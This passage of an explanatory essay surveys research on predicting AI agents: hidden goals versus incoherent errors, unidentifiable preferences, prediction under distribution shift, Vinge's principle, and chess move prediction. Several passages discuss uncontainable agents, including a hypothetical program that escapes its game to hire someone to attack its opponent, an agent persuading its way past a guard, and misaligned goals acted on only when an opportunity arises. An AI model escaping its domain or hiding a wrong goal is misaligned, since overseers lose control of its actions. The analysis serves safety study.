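In all the tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, although both were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, or combining several of its answers, reduced the incoherence.

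Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also report a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, but this is only evidence about people's impressions.

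Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports this only in part. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more predictable. For example, if a model's total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the share from variance rises from 25% to 50%, its incoherence has doubled even though its variance has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05.

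Bias does not necessarily come from a wrong goal either. A model that always misremembers the same date makes a consistent error, but that is no reason to think it has a goal of getting the date wrong. Conversely, an agent with a wrong goal might act on it only when it notices an opportunity, which would show up as variance. All the models in the experiments date from 2025, and much more capable ones may fail differently. The results still give observers a reason not to assume that every failure comes from a hidden goal.

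### The same behaviour from different goals

If an agent's errors are consistent, an observer may be unable to tell whether they are errors. For example, the games of the chess beginner who never moves a knight backwards will look the same whether he wants to win and overlooks these moves or dislikes retreating so much that he would rather lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which says how much it values each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ has to find a pair for which

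$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. The beginner may want nothing and play his moves regardless. He may want to make exactly the moves he makes, and be perfectly rational. Or he may want to avoid exactly those moves, and always do the opposite of what he wants. We can also reverse both parts of any explanation. If his play fits someone who wants to win and has certain blind spots, it fits equally well someone who wants to lose, has the same blind spots, and chooses the moves he thinks least likely to lose.

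Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the absurd pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so these are among the simplest explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases will be more complex. The reversed explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the original, so it is about as simple.

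This part of the result is less certain than the proof that every reward function fits, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but nobody has precisely defined what makes a language reasonable.

The ambiguity doesn't matter to an observer who already knows the whole policy, since every pair that fits it predicts the same actions. It matters when the agent's planner changes. Suppose the beginner takes lessons and learns to notice knight retreats. He will start to play them if he had been overlooking them, but not if he dislikes them. The ambiguity also matters to anybody who wants to help him. Building on earlier work by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever a helper does, some reward function fits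 the agent's behaviour and makes the helper's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Watching the agent in more situations won't solve the problem, although it would if the observer knew he was perfectly rational. His behaviour after the lessons also fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, he may not care about winning and just do whatever his teacher recommends. So the observer has to assume something about the planner or the goal that she can't derive from behaviour alone. The exponential choice rule is one such assumption. Almost everyone would agree that the beginner wants to win, and Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement to show that people already share many of these assumptions.

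### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer may know exactly what an agent wants, and that it always makes the best choice given its beliefs, but still be unable to predict its behaviour because she doesn't know those beliefs. In the theorem by Richens and Everitt, she could work them out by changing the agent's surroundings and seeing how it responded. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how well she can predict the agent's behaviour in new surroundings if she has only watched it in familiar ones.

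They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its world model correctly predicts the results of each of its possible decisions in its familiar surroundings. The observer has seen the agent make every decision many times and recorded the results, so she knows, as the agent does, how likely each result is after each decision. But the agent's world model also contains beliefs about what would happen if something in its surroundings changed, and these beliefs may be wrong.

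In their main example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, simplified to a variable $Z$ that is either 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is. She wants to predict which treatment the system will choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1.

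The table shows two world models the system might have. A 1 under a treatment means the treatment works for that type of patient, and a 0 means it doesn't.

| Patient type | Usual $Z$ | Usual result, treatment 0 | Usual result, treatment 1 | Model A with drug, treatment 0 | Model A with drug, treatment 1 | Model B with drug, treatment 0 | Model B with drug, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
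| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, both models give the same results, so an observer cannot determine which one the system has from any amount of data on ordinary patients. Under either model, the system prefers treatment 1, which works for 60% of these patients. With the drug, the expected utilities of treatments 0 and 1 are 0.2 and 0.8 under model A, so the system will still choose treatment 1. Under model B they are 0.8 and 0.4, so it will switch to treatment 0.

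The models' predictions agree for types 1 and 4 because the drug changes nothing for them. Their $Z$ was already 1, so the ordinary data show how they respond. The predictions differ for the other three types, whom nobody has observed with $Z = 1$.

The paper's first theorem turns this observation into a test. For each decision, the observer works out the lowest and highest expected utility that the agent could assign to it, given the data. To get the lowest, she assumes that the treatment would fail for everybody whose $Z$ was not already 1. To get the highest, she assumes that it would work for all of them. She can rule out a decision $d^*$ if even its highest value is below the lowest value of some other decision $d$. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the condition is

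$$P_d(Z{=}1, Y{=}1) > P_{d^*}(Z{=}1, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_{d^*}(Z{=}1),$$

where $Y=1$ means that the treatment worked.

In the example, treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, so its expected utility with the drug is between 0.4 and 1. For treatment 0 the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. She could predict the choice better if more patients already had $Z$ at 1. Suppose 90% of them did, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of those patients while treatment 0 worked for 30%. The expected utility would then be at least 0.72 for treatment 1 and at most 0.37 for treatment 0, so she could be certain the system would choose treatment 1.

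Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in the new surroundings if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two treatments. With ten, she might be able to rule out a dangerous one without knowing which of the others the agent will choose, and that may be enough for safety.

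The converse of the theorem also holds. If the test fails for a decision, some world model that fits all the data makes that decision better than any given alternative, while another that fits equally well makes it worse. Further analysis of the same data can't help, so the observer needs different data or further assumptions. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges, for instance if an experimenter has already fixed some of the relevant variables in some of them.

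If the observer and the agent know that the cause of some variable has changed, but not how, then she can't rule out any decision, however much data she has. Knowing what the new patients are like can help, but it isn't always enough. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the medical system to older patients, 90% of whom have $Z$ at 1, compared with 40% before, and their method still can't rule out either treatment. The method is not exact when the nature of the change is unknown, so an agent may be predictable even when the method doesn't show it.

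Even in familiar surroundings, an observer cannot infer all of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person affected would have had the same expected outcome had she belonged to a different group. Whatever an agent does, its decisions are fair in this sense under some world model, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent believes it is being unfair.

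Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions to allow for an agent whose world model is slightly wrong even about familiar surroundings, or whose goal is closely related to the one the observer has in mind but not identical. In the medical example, the system might have its own idea of what counts as healthy, which agrees with the official test at least 90% of the time when the test shows that a patient is well. The next table shows how much worse the system might consider each treatment than the other. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure were below zero.

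| Assumption | How much worse treatment 1 might be | How much worse treatment 0 might be |
|---|---|---|
| World model fits the data exactly | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| World model's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Goal is only closely related to the official one | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The figures get worse, though not dramatically. But if the observer knew nothing about how the two goals were related, both figures would be 1, the largest possible value, and the data would be useless. The observer can make a similar adjustment for an agent that doesn't notice small differences in utility, by ruling out a decision only if she can show that an alternative is better by some margin. If she and the agent both know how causes work in the agent's surroundings, the ranges become narrower.

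These results concern what an observer can be certain of, so they treat every world model that fits the data as equally possible. She may have good reasons to think that some are more plausible. If she considered model A three times as likely as model B and ruled out all others, she could predict treatment 1 with 75% confidence. She could also tell the two models apart by giving the system one patient who takes the second drug and seeing what it chooses. But the theorem already assumes that she knows the goal, the available decisions and all the results the agent has seen. She will find it harder to predict an agent that knows of a treatment she has never heard of.

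## Why a more capable agent's actions cannot be listed in advance

An observer may know an agent's goal and all its beliefs and still fail to predict its actions, because the agent is better than she is at working out what to do. She can't find Kasparov's best moves by imagining herself in his place, and no value of $\beta$ can represent a player who finds better moves than she can. Vinge's principle generalises these failures.

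### Vinge's principle

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes his 2001 remark that writers face this problem whenever they think about creating intelligences greater than their own. In 1993, Vinge wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were running into "an opaque wall across the future". Arbital uses the name Vinge's Law for the rule that a fictional character can't be smarter than the author.

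Fiction writers have some ways round this. A novelist can spend a week on an answer that her detective gives at once, and she decides which of his guesses are right. A chess player facing a stronger opponent has neither advantage.

The argument for the principle is short. Suppose an observer could tell where Deep Blue would move in every position. She could then sit down at a board, make those moves herself, and win as often as Deep Blue does. If $\pi$ is Deep Blue's policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is her prediction of it, then

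$$\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s) \ \text{ for every position } s$$

means that she has the same policy and will get the same results. If she can't get those results, her prediction must be wrong in at least one position. The argument also covers an agent that chooses partly at random. An observer who knew the exact probability of every move in every position could draw her own moves with those probabilities, and would do equally well on average.

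The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The course of history depends partly on what people discover, and Popper argued that no scientific method can predict future discoveries, because we can't know today what we will know only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically.

In both arguments, a detailed enough prediction would give the observer what she is supposed to lack. But Popper's observer is trying to predict her own future knowledge, or her society's, while Vinge's is trying to predict another agent that already exists. A third agent, smarter than both, might predict that other agent easily. Vinge's observer would also gain less from a successful prediction. Somebody who can state a future theory in full already has the theory, but somebody who correctly predicts a queen sacrifice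 may not know why it wins. Both arguments allow vaguer predictions. We might be confident that mathematicians will settle a question within ten years without knowing the answer, just as we can be confident that Deep Blue will win.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presents the Deep Blue argument as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that nobody can predict its specific actions "precisely and consistently", even if they know its final goals. He accepts that statistical predictions may still be better than chance.

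The contradiction shows only that everybody will get at least one decision wrong. Most decisions may still be easy to predict. When a chess program is in check and has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. If a few surprising moves decide most games, an observer could predict 99 out of 100 moves and still be a far weaker player than the program. She would have more trouble predicting a whole game, because errors accumulate.

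A person predicting a machine's moves also has to finish in time. A commenter on Arbital's page asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle, she could get exactly the same moves. But Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, mentions a 1990 forecast about a machine that examines a billion positions a second. A person who needed one second per position would take nearly 32 years to reproduce one second of its search. The commenter concluded that Deep Blue is better than us only if there is a time limit. The proof therefore needs "smarter" to include speed. Without a time limit, a patient person might make all the same decisions as the machine, and there would be no contradiction.

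The argument also assumes that the observer can use her predictions when she acts herself. This is true in chess, where she can make any move that Deep Blue can. But a nurse who has watched a surgeon perform the same operation hundreds of times may be able to predict every cut without having the skill to make it. Or she may know what he will do next only because he reaches for a particular instrument, a clue she wouldn't have if she operated alone.

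Finally, the observer has to make the predictions by her own thinking. According to Arbital, the designer of a chess program stronger than any human gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". With a copy of the program, she can predict every move without understanding any of them, if she has enough computing power to run it. Similarly, someone who cheats at chess by secretly getting his moves from a program on his phone predicts the program perfectly and plays as well as it does, but he hasn't become any smarter. The principle still holds if we count the phone as part of the player, since the two together are as capable as the program. But then it implies only that a person would need equally capable help to predict a smarter agent, not that she can't predict one.

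### Predicting an expert and performing like one

Vinge assumes that anyone who can predict an expert can perform like one. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) question a similar assumption in machine learning. Engineers can turn a model that predicts an expert into an agent by having it take the actions it predicts the expert would take. Douglas and colleagues claim that this agent is usually less capable than the expert, even if the model predicts as well as its data allow.

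One reason is that an expert may know something that a model predicting the expert's actions can't see. For example, a trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so he always makes a profit. A model that sees only his trades and their results gives buying and selling equal probability, and correctly predicts a profit after either. If the model trades by itself, it chooses at random and still predicts a profit every time, but it loses money half the time.

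An experiment tested this with a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The model learned from experts who knew the code. It could learn the correct settings of ten switches, which were the same in every game, but it had to guess the other five, which changed at random. Because the experts' choices had always been right, the model tended to treat its own guesses as evidence that the lock was now open. It found the code in about 16% of games. Further training on its own attempts removed most of this false confidence, but the model still found the code in only about 17% of games.

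A model may also perform badly because it learned from players of mixed ability. For example, in a game where each player chooses diamonds or hearts three times, a player who starts with hearts might win half the time, whatever she chooses next. A player who starts with diamonds wins if she chooses diamonds all three times, and otherwise loses. If the players choose at random, half of them start with diamonds, but only a quarter of those win, compared with half of those who start with hearts. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with hearts. A model that learned from these players and is asked to play like a winner will start with hearts two thirds of the time. It would always win if it started with diamonds, because it would then choose diamonds twice more, as every winner who started with diamonds did.

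Retraining the model on its own winning games solves this problem. In the card game, the probability of starting with diamonds rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this kind, repeated retraining converges on the best possible policy. They also tested the method on tic-tac-toe, using a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. When they asked the model to win and let it move first, it averaged 0.71 points a game against a random opponent, with a draw counting as half a point. After two rounds of retraining, it averaged 0.83.

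These examples don't refute the argument about Deep Blue. The trading model couldn't predict whether the trader would buy or sell, and the card model was predicting a crowd instead of one expert. An observer who sees everything an expert sees and correctly predicts each of his moves can still copy him. But the examples show that very good predictions of experts are not enough to match them, which matters because nobody predicts a real expert perfectly. Retraining also shows that the model can eventually outperform everyone it learned from, and then predicting those people will not be enough to predict the model.

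### Chess moves in practice

Experiments can measure how many moves an observer gets wrong, and chess provides a lot of data. The strongest chess players today are programs called engines. Players have ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) studied games from Lichess, a website where people play each other and where the average rating was 1525 at the time. It tested how often different programs picked the move that the human had played, using positions from games between players rated from 1100 to 1999.

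Stockfish, an engine that searches through possible continuations, picked the human's move between 33% and 41% of the time. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. Stockfish predicted stronger players more accurately, even when the researchers weakened it by limiting how many moves ahead it could look. Its strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost every level. A human teacher who looks only a move or two ahead may do better at predicting a beginner, but probably because she knows what beginners tend to notice.

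McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained nine neural networks, called Maia, on human games. Each learned from players in a different rating range and was most accurate at predicting the moves of players close to that range. Their highest accuracies were between 51% and 53%. Maia picks a move without looking ahead. When the researchers added a search for good continuations, its accuracy fell by five to ten percentage points. Working out what would best serve the player's goal therefore made the predictions worse, at least for players like these.

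The table shows how often several programs picked the same move as two much stronger ones. The number after Maia is the rating of the players it learned from. The numbers after Leela are on a separate scale for comparing its versions.

| Program | Same move as Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | Same move as Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 42% | 57% |
| Maia 1900 | 46% | 63% |
| Leela 1000 | 23% | 28% |
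| Leela 3200 | 47% | – |
| Stockfish, 1 deep | 45% | 47% |
| Stockfish, 11 deep | 69% | 47% |

A "move" in the column heading is a single turn by one player. Maia 1900 matched the strong Stockfish on fewer than half of its moves, as Vinge's principle might suggest. But Leela 3200, a far stronger player than Maia, did only one percentage point better. Stockfish searching to depth 11 did much better than either, presumably because it is nearly the same program. Choosing moves in a similar way seems to matter more here than strength. Nobody designed the Maia networks to predict engines, so a program trained on Stockfish's games might do much better.

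Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple rule, that an agent's actions will surprise an observer in proportion to the difference in intelligence between them. The chess results don't fit this rule well, because the strongest versions of Stockfish are further above a weak player than the weakened versions are, but predict his moves better. Some mismatches aren't due to intelligence, since two perfect players could choose different moves when several are about equally good. All the programs McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared predicted human moves more accurately when one move was clearly best.

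The computer scientist Kenneth Regan uses a chess engine's evaluations to predict how humans play. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, he and Haworth take these values from an engine so much stronger than the best humans that they call it "relatively omniscient". They describe a player by two numbers, which measure how sensitive the player is to differences in value and how consistently he plays. According to *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, a set of slides on this approach, the model has no information about the pieces or the board except what the engine's values reveal. It works like the exponential choice rule, but with the engine's values in place of the observer's own.

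An observer can predict the moves of players much better than she is by using values from an engine that is stronger than they are. She can't predict the strongest engine this way, because no stronger engine is available to supply the values.

In *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019), Regan reports testing his models on especially difficult positions, in which at least ten moves are within a quarter of a pawn of the best one. Novices rated between 1000 and 1200 played the engine's top move 17.76% of the time, and elite players rated between 2600 and 2800 played it 30.85% of the time. His older model always treats the engine's top move as the most likely, so it predicted moves correctly at those same rates. A newer model accounts for weaker players' tendency to fall for moves that look good at first but turn out badly when the engine searches deeper. It correctly predicted 20.04% of the novices'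 moves and 34.64% of the elite players'.

With the help of a strong enough engine, better human players are easier to predict than weaker ones, because they find the good move more often. Regan's model also predicts frequencies accurately. It predicts that a player rated 2700 will find the engine's top-ranked move in 31.07% of these positions, very close to the rate elite players achieved. This accuracy doesn't give anyone an elite player's skill, because playing like one requires the right probabilities in each position, not just on average.

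Predictions of human chess moves have continued to improve. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. On the same test, the original Maia scored 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0%, and a larger model called Allie 55.9%. Maia-3 uses both players' ratings and the seven previous positions, which help because players' earlier moves reveal their plans. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

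Maia-3 predicts the moves that players at a given level tend to make. Researchers have also adapted earlier Maia networks to individual players. *Matilda* reports that this improves accuracy by four or five percentage points but required at least 5,000 games from each player. A more recent method can start from about 20. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that no method could come close to 100% accuracy for amateurs, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. An observer who fails to predict an amateur's move has therefore not necessarily missed any of the player's reasoning.

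### Small games and rich domains

Vinge's principle doesn't apply to a game that the observer can play perfectly herself. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect program can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. The observer may not be able to predict which square the program will choose, since every opening move leads to a draw with perfect play, but its choice can't give it an advantage over her. If the program never changes, she can find out its choice by reading its code. Yampolskiy is otherwise very pessimistic about controlling machines, but he accepts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and explainable.

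Tic-tac-toe is an exception to the principle because it is small enough for people to work out the best play from every position, and closed, meaning that nothing outside the grid can affect the game. Chess is also closed, but it has too many continuations for a person or a computer to examine them all. Such a domain is rich, because a better player can always find something that a weaker one overlooks. A domain can also be rich because nobody fully understands how it works. For example, someone trying to persuade a stranger has no complete list of what might change the stranger's mind.

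An agent playing a game with fixed rules may still be able to act outside the game. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but an observer who relies on a domain being small has to check that the agent can't act outside it, as well as knowing the rules.

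### Options the observer cannot imagine

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if the observer can't think of all the strategies it might use. The standard example is a smarter agent in a rich domain, but Arbital points out that a less capable agent can also be uncontainable if it searches among options that humans find hard to explore. Suppose a program designs shelf brackets by trying thousands of random shapes. An engineer may design better brackets on the whole and still be unable to guess what the program will produce. Arbital suggests that most stories about algorithms doing surprising things are of this type.

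Similarly, in the chess data, the weaker engine was harder to predict than the stronger one. Maia 1100 picked the same move as the very strong Leela 3200 in 57% of positions, but agreed with the weak Leela 1000 in only 32%. Some of the disagreement with Leela 1000 is noise, because it is an early version that still played close to randomly.

Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts the observer doesn't know, so that she wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if she saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century would have understood how running cold river water over a house's surfaces could cool it, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. In chess, by contrast, a beginner who can't see the point of a sacrifice by Kasparov already knows all the rules, and a patient teacher could show him why it wins.

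Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides about how often agents will be strongly uncontainable. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and new ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, although they were the same species, and it would be odd if our generation were the first to know all the true laws of nature. On the other hand, we understand some domains so well that we can be fairly sure no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who argues that we can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid.

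These arguments are compatible because they concern different domains. An observer can safely rule out some actions in chemistry while having little idea what is possible in persuasion. But an agent that can act in both needs only one strategy she hasn't thought of to surprise her. If it wants to get through a locked door, knowing that it can't dissolve the steel with water won't help her guess what it might say to the guard.

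## Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

An observer may be confident that an agent will talk its way past a guard without being able to guess what it will say. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which Arbital describes as becoming less sure of a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions and more sure of their final result. Vinge's principle explains why the observer can't predict the actions. Her confidence about the result has to come from what she knows about the agent's goal and its ability to reach it.

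### The same moves but a different game

In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky makes the same guesses for Kasparov's chess moves as for those of his opponent, Mr. G, so only his forecast of the result reflects his belief that Kasparov is stronger. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on Kasparov winning. He might give 70% to a Kasparov win, 25% to a draw and 5% to a win for Mr. G.

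Chess players often forecast the result of a game without forecasting its moves. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. Anyone can check this against the results of thousands of games without looking at the moves.

Arbital sharpens the contrast with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move. Even a beginner can be well calibrated, meaning that the things she calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time. If there are 20 legal moves, she can give each one 5%, and exactly one of the 20 will happen. She can do better by giving lower probabilities to moves that obviously lose a piece. RandomBlue picks each move at random according to the probabilities she would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position.

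On every turn, the observer makes the same forecast for RandomBlue's move as for Deep Blue's, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Suppose she always assigns a total probability of 10% to moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has seen something she hasn't. If that figure is well calibrated, each player will make about three such moves in 30. Deep Blue's will probably be good moves, while RandomBlue's will probably just be blunders. RandomBlue is even weaker than the observer, because she would always play the best move she could find, and RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time.

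An observer with unlimited computing power could not hold both of these views. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

$$P(m_1,\dots,m_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(m_t\mid m_1,\dots,m_{t-1}).$$

If she plays the same way against both opponents, each move in a given game has the same probability against either, and so does the complete game. The moves determine who wins, so her chance of winning must also be the same. To discover the conflict, she would have to calculate the probabilities of more games than anybody could list. A logically omniscient observer would already have done so. Such an observer would also know from the rules alone which moves lose, and would not expect a perfect player to make them.

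An ordinary observer should therefore not calculate her chances against Deep Blue from her forecasts of its moves. That calculation would imply that Deep Blue often blunders, and she has good reason to think it doesn't.

In chess, everyone can see the whole position, so the observer is missing only the consequences of what she already knows. In other settings, an agent may know facts that she doesn't. She can then predict that it will succeed without predicting its action, even if she can work out everything that follows from what she knows.

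### The value of the best option

A building has ten exits, each unlocked with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The caretaker knows which ones are unlocked, wants to leave, and has time to try only one. An observer who can't tell the doors apart gives each a 10% chance of being the one he tries. But he will fail only if all ten are locked, which has a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so the observer can be 99.9% sure that he will get out.

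A stranger who picks a door at random is also 10% likely to try each one, but he gets out only half the time. The table shows what happens with different numbers of doors.

| Doors | Chance of trying any given door | Caretaker gets out | Stranger gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 99.9999% | 50% |

Extra doors make the caretaker's choice harder to predict and his escape easier to predict.

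A general inequality lies behind this. Let $V_i$ be the value of option $i$ to the agent, which the observer doesn't know. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i V_i\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[V_i].$$

The left-hand side is what she should expect from an agent that knows all the values and takes the best option. The right-hand side is what she could expect if she chose in its place, using only her own information. The inequality holds because the best option is always at least as good as any particular option, so it is at least as good on average. In the example, the two sides are 0.999 and 0.5. The two sides are equal only if some option is certain to be at least as good as all the others, in which case the agent's extra knowledge makes no difference.

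The size of the gap depends on the options. If all ten doors open onto a yard with a single gate, and the gate is open half the time, the caretaker's chance of escape is at most 50%. If the doors are independent but each is unlocked only 1% of the time, he escapes a building with ten doors about 10% of the time and a building with 500 doors about 99% of the time.

The forecast also depends on how well the agent can tell good options from bad ones. Suppose the caretaker remembers the state of each door correctly only 80% of the time, and tries one he believes is unlocked. With ten doors he gets out about 80% of the time, and adding more doors would hardly help. The forecast is strongest when there are many independent ways to succeed and the agent can reliably recognise one that works.

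### Learning from a surprising move

If Kasparov surprises an observer by sacrificing his queen, she should raise her estimate of the move. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if, within some domain, its strategy always serves its preferences at least as well as the best strategy she can think of. If such an agent picks move $z$, then to its knowledge

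$$EU(z) > EU(y) \quad\text{for every other move } y,$$

leaving aside ties. A move that she considered unlikely had to beat all the moves she thought better, so it is probably much better than she thought.

Suppose a player can make a quiet move, which wins 60% of the time, or sacrifice his queen. The observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the sacrifice works. If it works, he wins 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, he wins 10% of the time. She therefore estimates that the sacrifice gives him a 14% chance of winning. The table compares three players. The expert knows whether the sacrifice works and plays it only if it does. The random player sacrifices 5% of the time, whether or not it works. The fallible player always sacrifices when it works, and does so 5% of the time when it doesn't.

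| Player | Chance of a sacrifice | Chance of winning before the move | Chance of winning after a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 62% | 90% |
| Random | 5% | 58% | 14% |
| Fallible | 10% | 59% | 51% |

The expert and the random player are equally likely to sacrifice, but a sacrifice is good news about the expert's game and bad news about the random player's. When the fallible player sacrifices, the observer raises her estimate of the sacrifice from 14% to 51%, because he may well have seen a reason to play it. But she lowers her forecast for the game, because he might have done better with the quiet move.

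A surprising action can be a sign that the outcome will be worse than expected, even when the agent is efficient. If a skilled captain throws his cargo overboard, an observer should conclude that this is better than keeping it, and also that the ship is in more trouble than she thought. She can infer from his choice how the options compare, but she has to judge separately whether the one he chose is better than she expected or the others are worse.

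She can also use efficiency to check other people's forecasts. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. Somebody predicts that it will follow plan X, but the observer can think of plan Y, which would produce more. She can then expect the agent not to follow X, unless Y has a flaw or X has an advantage that she missed. She can't conclude that it will follow Y, because there may be an even better plan.

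Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing such an agent as a machine that looks into the future after every possible output and produces the output that leads to the most paperclips. The metaphor is meant to discourage anthropomorphic errors, such as picturing the agent as a mind that people could talk into trading with them. The machine would trade only if trade were part of the plan that really produces the most paperclips. The metaphor exaggerates what an agent can do, since the machine could find a 4096-bit encryption key at once by looking for the future in which the key works.

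Few agents are efficient in more than a narrow domain. Arbital compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A person might notice that the older engine moves its queen too often, and use this to predict its moves. An ordinary player can't detect any such habit in the newer engine, so she can say only that its moves probably help it win. However, Arbital says that a grandmaster with hours to think might sometimes find a better move than the engines of that time.

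Companies are much less efficient. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had known for years that he was the wrong choice. An observer who assumed that the company always maximised its profits would have expected it to dismiss him sooner. One commenter applied the same test to Google Maps and thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a route that looks stupid really is.

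Another commenter objected that discussions of capable AI rarely need to assume an agent that is better than people at everything, since real systems are better at some things and worse at others. The reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. For example, a forecaster can predict that the caretaker will get out by assuming only that he knows about the doors.

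### How the prediction depends on the observer

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, uses the term "Vingean agency" for how an agent appears to someone who thinks it is smarter than they are in every way. In his example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and will pursue her goals at least as effectively as the best plan he can think of. He can't predict her actions, so he narrows down what will happen by asking what would be good for her goals. He has little need to model her beliefs separately, because he doesn't expect them to be wrong in any particular direction. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, he can infer that there is probably cheese on the left.

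Vingean agency disappears once Bob can calculate each of Alice's turns, because knowing that she wants cheese no longer improves his forecast. Similarly, somebody who doesn't know how ants find the food in her kitchen can predict only that they will find it. An expert on ants could predict their path, although even she may find it quicker to assume that they will reach the food.

This is why the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem helps little with such predictions. It starts from all of an agent's preferences between lotteries, including lotteries the agent will never face. Anyone who knew all these preferences could already predict the agent's choices without inferring them from a goal.

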